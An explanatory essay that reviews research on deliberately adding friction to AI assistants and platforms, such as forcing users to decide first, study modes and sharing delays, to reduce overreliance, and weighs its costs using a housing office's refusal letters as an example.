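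Designers usually judge a device by how efficiently it helps somebody do a task. In 2001, Lars Hallnäs and Johan Redström introduced "slow technology", which aimed instead to give people time to reflect. Hallnäs (2015), in *On the philosophy of slow technology*, describes their programme as reversing the usual priority and looking for "slowness in use". Odom (2014) tried this in people's homes with Photobox, a device that occasionally prints a few photographs from its owner's online collection. The owners found it frustrating at first but came to accept it. They used the photographs to think about the past and became interested in their collections again.

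Nobody was waiting for those photographs, though. A tenant with a leaking ceiling doesn't benefit from slowness itself, so a delay in an office has to improve something else, such as the officer's decision.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Doctors who make a wrong diagnosis often have the knowledge they need but combine the facts badly. Hospitals have therefore tried checklists, short pauses and a requirement that doctors explicitly rule out an alternative. These steps, which researchers call cognitive forcing functions, interrupt a quick judgement at the moment of decision so that the person has to reason.

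Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the idea to AI advice to reduce overreliance, which means following a wrong suggestion when you would have done better alone. Showing people the AI's reasons had not solved the problem. People seemed to take the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence, without checking its content.

In the experiment, 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and chose a substitute for the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI, which was sometimes wrong, offered suggestions with explanations. In the ordinary designs, the suggestions and explanations appeared immediately. In the forcing designs, people had to make their own choice first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

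The forcing designs reduced overreliance compared with the ordinary ones, but didn't eliminate it. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than those who don't. Choosing between ingredients is much simpler than working with a current AI assistant, but the conflict between what helps people and what they like has turned up repeatedly since.

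### Six obstacles in a chatbot

A chatbot user can copy a whole paragraph without deciding anything about its contents. For *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) built six chatbots that each put a different obstacle into every exchange. They asked 24 people to each write eight paragraphs of 50 to 80 words on general topics, such as nuclear power. Each person wrote one paragraph with each of the six chatbots, one with an ordinary chatbot and one without AI. The chatbots ran on GPT-4o, an old model.

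After each paragraph, participants rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they felt the writing was their own. The average rating with the ordinary chatbot was 2.00.

| How the person worked | Increase in ownership rating |
|---|---|
| Wrote alone | +2.71 |
| Got only questions from the chatbot | +2.25 |
| Had to write at least 20 words, for a reply about half as long | +1.92 |
| Got one sentence at a time | +1.38 |
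| Moved a slider to see the reply for 15 seconds | +1.21 |
| Drafted an answer before the chatbot replied | +1.04 |
| Held down four keys to see the reply | +1.00 |

Every obstacle increased people's workload and slowed them down. People took an average of 3.15 minutes with the ordinary chatbot, and the 20-word rule added another 3.41. But most obstacles also helped people remember what they had written. In a test at the end of the session, scored from 0 to 1, people averaged 0.38 for paragraphs written with the ordinary chatbot and about 0.78 for those written with the chatbot that only asked questions.

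They scored 0.88 for the paragraphs they had written alone. They also finished these faster, on average, than the ones they wrote with any of the obstructed chatbots. Somebody who wanted to remember such a short text and feel that it was theirs would have done best to write it alone. Chen and Gero didn't compare the quality of the paragraphs, so the chatbots may have improved the writing.

Of the obstacles, the questions helped some writers develop an argument, while the slider and the four keys made people think about how to get the text back. One person met the 20-word rule by typing long strings of single letters, and another pasted in the chatbot's earlier replies. Even good questions came at the wrong time for one participant, who had already settled on an argument and wanted evidence for it.

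Asking people for a draft first was the only obstacle that didn't significantly improve their memory. Chen and Gero suggest that people could contribute an idea and then copy the chatbot's polished version without reading it closely. The study had only 24 participants, so this is a guess, but a useful warning for the housing office. An officer might write "refuse, no evidence of damp" and then send the assistant's letter unread.

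### Making the chatbot wait for an argument

A fixed obstacle delays everyone equally, including people who have already thought about the task. Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this in *Who Thinks First?* with a method they call Engage-to-Unlock. At first, the chatbot guides the writer but doesn't write for them. Once a second AI system finds a position and at least one supporting argument in the draft, the writer can ask the chatbot to produce text.

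The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, had 398 people write an essay about the four-day working week from four short summaries of evidence. One group wrote without AI, one used an ordinary chatbot, and one used Engage-to-Unlock. In a time-matched group, each person could ask for text after the same delay as somebody in the Engage-to-Unlock group, regardless of what they had written by then. Everyone then worked without AI to judge eight AI-written passages about the same material, four of which contained errors.

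| Group | Minutes writing | Minutes judging passages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 22.6 | 21.0 | 43.6 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 23.3 | 22.2 | 45.5 |
| Engage-to-Unlock | 28.0 | 17.4 | 45.4 |
| Time-matched delay | 27.6 | 20.3 | 47.9 |

The Engage-to-Unlock group took longer to write than the ordinary chatbot group but saved the same amount of time when judging the passages. The saving was 4.8 minutes, or 0.48 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's results vary). The groups were about equally accurate, with 62% to 66% of their judgements correct. Text copied from the chatbot made up 27% of the average essay in the Engage-to-Unlock group and 47% in the ordinary chatbot group. The Engage-to-Unlock group reported more effort, 5.15 against 4.47 on a seven-point scale, but the researchers detected no difference in frustration.

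Su and colleagues suggest that people who think about the material early understand it better and can then judge other texts faster. That sounds plausible, but the people without AI had to do all the thinking themselves and took 21 minutes over the passages, so something else may have made the Engage-to-Unlock group faster.

It is also unclear how much the requirement for an argument added. The time-matched group spent about as long writing and copied about as little, with 25% of the average essay coming from the chatbot. The Engage-to-Unlock group judged the passages 2.9 minutes faster (0.30 standard deviations) and sent more messages to the chatbot (7.7 compared with 5.4). But the researchers recruited the time-matched group separately, and because of a fault in the timer, 14 of its 94 members never got their scheduled access. Both groups started with a chatbot that guided them, so the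 guidance may have mattered more than the lock. A group that could choose between guidance and finished text from the start would have helped settle this.

The delay didn't guarantee any thinking. Of the 60 people in the time-matched group who got access before submitting their essays, 38 had not yet written both a position and a supporting argument at that point, and 16 of them still had an empty page.

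### Planning questions for office workers

In *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026), Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues at Microsoft Research tested friction on tasks closer to ordinary office work. They had 297 American workers write two briefs with an AI assistant, one about a four-day week for city employees and one about hybrid working for a client. For the first brief, 153 workers used a "metacognitive scaffold", a set of prompts that help people plan and monitor their own thinking. When someone asked for a draft, the program first asked what the message was, who would read it and what the reader should do afterwards. It then offered choices about the analysis, the structure and the issues to consider. The other 144 used an ordinary chatbot, and everyone used it for the second brief.

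An AI judge scored the briefs from 1 to 4, and the researchers expressed the difference between the groups like this:

effect size = (average score with scaffold − average score without) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

The effect size was 0.29 for the first brief. If scores follow a bell curve, a random brief from the scaffold group would outscore one from the other group about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. For the second brief, which nobody wrote with the scaffold, the effect size was 0.21, or about 56%. Human raters who read a sample of the briefs also favoured the scaffold group, but they saw the original layout, which may have influenced them. The AI judge saw plain text.

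People who used the scaffold took an average of 27.8 minutes over the first brief, while the others took 16.4. Scaffold users also reported a higher mental load (4.71 compared with 3.96 on a ten-point scale), rated the AI as less helpful and felt less in control. On the second brief both groups took about 11 minutes, but people who had used the scaffold still gave the AI clearer goals. The 11 extra minutes on the first brief would be well worth it if the better habits lasted for a year of briefs. However, both tasks took place in the same session, so nobody knows how long the habits would last.

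Three days later, 65% of the scaffold group could name the topic of their first brief, compared with 46% of the others. The result is encouraging but uncertain, because only 159 people answered the follow-up survey and naming a topic is an easy test.

People's comments help explain why they liked the scaffold less. Some wanted more time to learn how to use it. Others found it hard to choose between goals, such as persuading readers and appealing to their emotions, because doing so takes some knowledge of how such briefs work. A question about the reader may help an experienced officer plan a letter, but a new officer may not know how to answer it.

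### Output that is hard to read or trust

Friction can also come from the AI's answer. In *Drag or Traction*, Kocaballi, Kizana and colleagues (2026) gave six designers a tool that suggested ideas for student products. In successive seven-minute tasks, they saw complete suggestions, text with every second word missing, words that appeared one at a time, and cryptic metaphors.

Some designers made good use of the obstacles, picking keywords out of the broken text or thinking up their own ideas while they waited. One said of the metaphors, "It didn't give me the answer, so I had to make it." Two designers mostly rejected the obstacles, including one who had copied the complete suggestions word for word and so was the sort of user the obstacles were meant for. Everyone saw the four versions in the same order, so tiredness may explain some of the dislike of the metaphors, which came last. The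 study gives no effect sizes, and with only six participants it can show how reactions differ but not how common each one is.

*It Matters How You Say It* (2026) tested advice that invites doubt. Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues asked 98 people to judge whether 40 factual claims were true. For each claim, participants gave a first answer and could then ask for advice, which came in one of eight styles. Some styles gave plain facts or a step-by-step explanation. Others raised questions, left out the crucial fact, or added something absurd or misleading.

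Average accuracy rose from 56% to 72% after advice. Plain facts and step-by-step explanations helped most, and the explanations raised accuracy by about 22 percentage points. Probing questions took people 18 seconds longer per claim than plain facts and produced no significant gain. For instance, people judging the false claim that Phil Knight created the sports company ASICS were asked how Nike and ASICS were connected, which doesn't help someone who doesn't know. Chen and Gero's writers did better with questions, probably because they were writing about their own opinions and could work out the answers themselves.

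Absurd advice raised accuracy by about 18 points, possibly because people think harder when they distrust an adviser. But suspicion alone could also have raised participants' scores without helping them tell true claims from false ones, because 26 of the 40 claims were false. Anyone who called every claim false would have scored 65%, well above participants' accuracy before advice. Each style of advice also came with its own five claims, so differences between the styles may partly reflect differences between the claims.

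Participants' favourite style added only loosely relevant background and didn't significantly improve their accuracy. Their confidence rose with every style, including those that didn't help. As in the experiments with meals and briefs, a satisfaction survey would have been a poor guide to what worked. But people can also dislike a friction because it doesn't help. Participants ranked a style that ended by raising alternative interpretations among the worst, and it took longer without significantly improving their answers.

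### How study modes work

Commercial assistants already offer some friction as an option. In July 2025 OpenAI added a Study Mode to ChatGPT, which takes a learner through a problem in steps instead of just answering it. Chen and Gero note that users can turn it on and off. Google's Gemini has a similar mode called Guided Learning.

A study mode doesn't need a separate AI model. Su and colleagues used the same Gemini model for both of their chatbot's modes and changed only the written instructions. Their guiding mode used the teaching instructions behind Guided Learning. It could help writers evaluate or develop a draft but would not write one. When OpenAI launched Study Mode, it said the mode also runs on special instructions, which it had written with teachers.

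In Su and colleagues' experiment, writers in the Engage-to-Unlock group sent 81% of their messages to the guiding mode, and only 46 of the 98 who gained access to the writing mode ever sent it a request. They may have liked being guided, but the program left them in the guiding mode until they switched, so the default may explain part of the result.

Inertia works against Study Mode because ChatGPT starts in its ordinary mode. A student who opens it the night before a deadline has to choose the slower mode when it is least attractive. Kewenig and colleagues expect people to decline optional support that feels unhelpful. In their second task, 40% of participants sent the AI a message that largely repeated the assignment's wording, even though the best briefs could earn a bonus.

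A school could start its pupils in a study mode and let the teacher decide when to turn it off. Results from the hint-giving tutor in the Turkish school trial suggest that this could prevent harm to learning, but not that it would improve learning.

### Slowing down a whole network

In the examples so far, the person who waits has mostly been the person who might benefit. On social media, one user's haste affects everyone who sees the post. In *The case against efficiency*, published in *npj Complexity*, Garland, Bak-Coleman and colleagues (2026) argue that platforms shouldn't be organised around efficiency. Companies make posting and sharing quick because this increases engagement and advertising revenue, but the researchers think deliberation and trust suffer as a result. They propose slowing people down through design to reduce polarisation, disinformation and abusive content without censorship.

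They treat a platform as a complex system, in which many small actions affect one another, and propose mapping friction in a "state space", a description of the conditions the system can be in. A calculation shows why this approach matters. Suppose 100 people share a false rumour, and each leads an average of 1.2 others to share it.

sharers in round 10 = 100 × 1.2¹⁰ ≈ 619

Now suppose a short pause before sharing puts off one person in five. Each sharer then leads to 0.96 others.

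sharers in round 10 = 100 × 0.96¹⁰ ≈ 66

A pause that hardly bothers any one user can stop a rumour from growing. Nobody decides which posts to remove, so its supporters don't regard it as censorship. But the pause also doesn't distinguish true posts from false ones, so it would slow a true flood warning just as much.

In *A perspective on friction interventions to curb the spread of misinformation*, Jahn, Rendsvig and colleagues (2025) propose a field experiment that combines the delay with learning: users who want to share something also learn about the platform's community standards. In their early simulations, friction alone reduced the number of posts without improving their quality, while a little friction combined with learning raised the average quality. The simulated users were programmed to learn, so the field experiment is needed to find out whether real users would.

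### Who chooses the friction, and who bears it?

An adult who wants an answer can reasonably resent a program that first demands their own thoughts. The designer may know more about overreliance, but the user knows their own circumstances, such as whether a child is crying in the next room. This objection is much weaker when a mistake would hurt someone else. An office that makes its officers read a tenant's appeal before refusing it protects the tenant, and few people think checklists insult surgeons by slowing them down.

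When a friction affects only the user, Kocaballi and colleagues recommend explaining what it is for and giving the user a way out. They admit that an easy way out may defeat the purpose. One solution is to let people commit in advance. Phones, for example, let their owners schedule "do not disturb" for every night. A student could similarly switch on a study mode in September for the whole term, and still turn it off in an emergency.

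Secret friction is harder to defend. Sabouri and colleagues warn against giving people deceptive advice without their knowledge and consent, even if it improves their average accuracy, because those who discover the trick may stop trusting the tool. A company can also call an obstacle thoughtful design when it mainly serves the company, as with a long questionnaire for customers who want to cancel. Australian officials also added friction deliberately when they left a phone number off the robodebt letters.

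Even friction meant to help users is harder on some people than on others. People needed two working hands to use the chatbot that hid its reply unless they held down four keys. A requirement to write 20 words is harder on slow typists and on people writing in a second language. Buçinca and colleagues compared results for people who differed in how much they liked thinking hard, and found that those who already liked it gained most. An average improvement can therefore hide a growing gap. A design team could make the same comparison between new and experienced staff, or between people with and without a disability.

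### Which friction is worth keeping?

Slowing people down doesn't necessarily give them worthwhile work to do. Holding down four keys takes effort but doesn't make anyone a better writer. In the more successful steps in these experiments, people did part of the job itself, such as taking a position or deciding who a brief was for. A designer who knows which part of the job matters may not need to slow anything down. For example, putting the tenant's letter beside the draft could help an officer read more easily and more carefully.

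When a delay seems necessary, the results suggest keeping it only if people can see its purpose, it makes them do something that matters to the task, and they have the time and knowledge to do it. The planning questions in Kewenig and colleagues' experiment were relevant to the task, but only some participants had the time and knowledge to answer them. The 15-second slider gave people nothing to do that mattered to the task. Explaining a slider's purpose might make it less irritating, but wouldn't make it part of writing.

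Suppose the housing office asks officers to write down their own decision, with a reason, before they see the assistant's draft of a refusal. The purpose of this step is easy to explain, and deciding is already part of the job. A trainee may not know enough to decide alone, so the office could let trainees discuss these cases with a colleague. The office would also need to allow time for the step. At three minutes per refusal, it would add four hours a month for 80 refusals, and officers would rush it if their target for letters per hour stayed the same.

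Whether four hours is too much depends on what the step prevents. Suppose 12 of the 80 drafts contain a mistake, and officers now catch six of them. If they would catch nine with the new step, the cost is:

240 minutes ÷ 3 extra mistakes caught = 80 minutes per mistake

It is worth taking 80 minutes to correct a mistake that could make a family lose its home. The same step might catch mistakes at the same rate in letters about bin collections, but 80 minutes is far too long to take over correcting one of those.

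The office would have to replace these guesses with its own figures. It could use the step for a random half of its refusals for six months and have a housing lawyer count the mistakes in both halves. The lawyer should also read what the officers wrote. If most of them typed "refuse" without a reason, they were treating the step as a formality, and the office should change or remove it.
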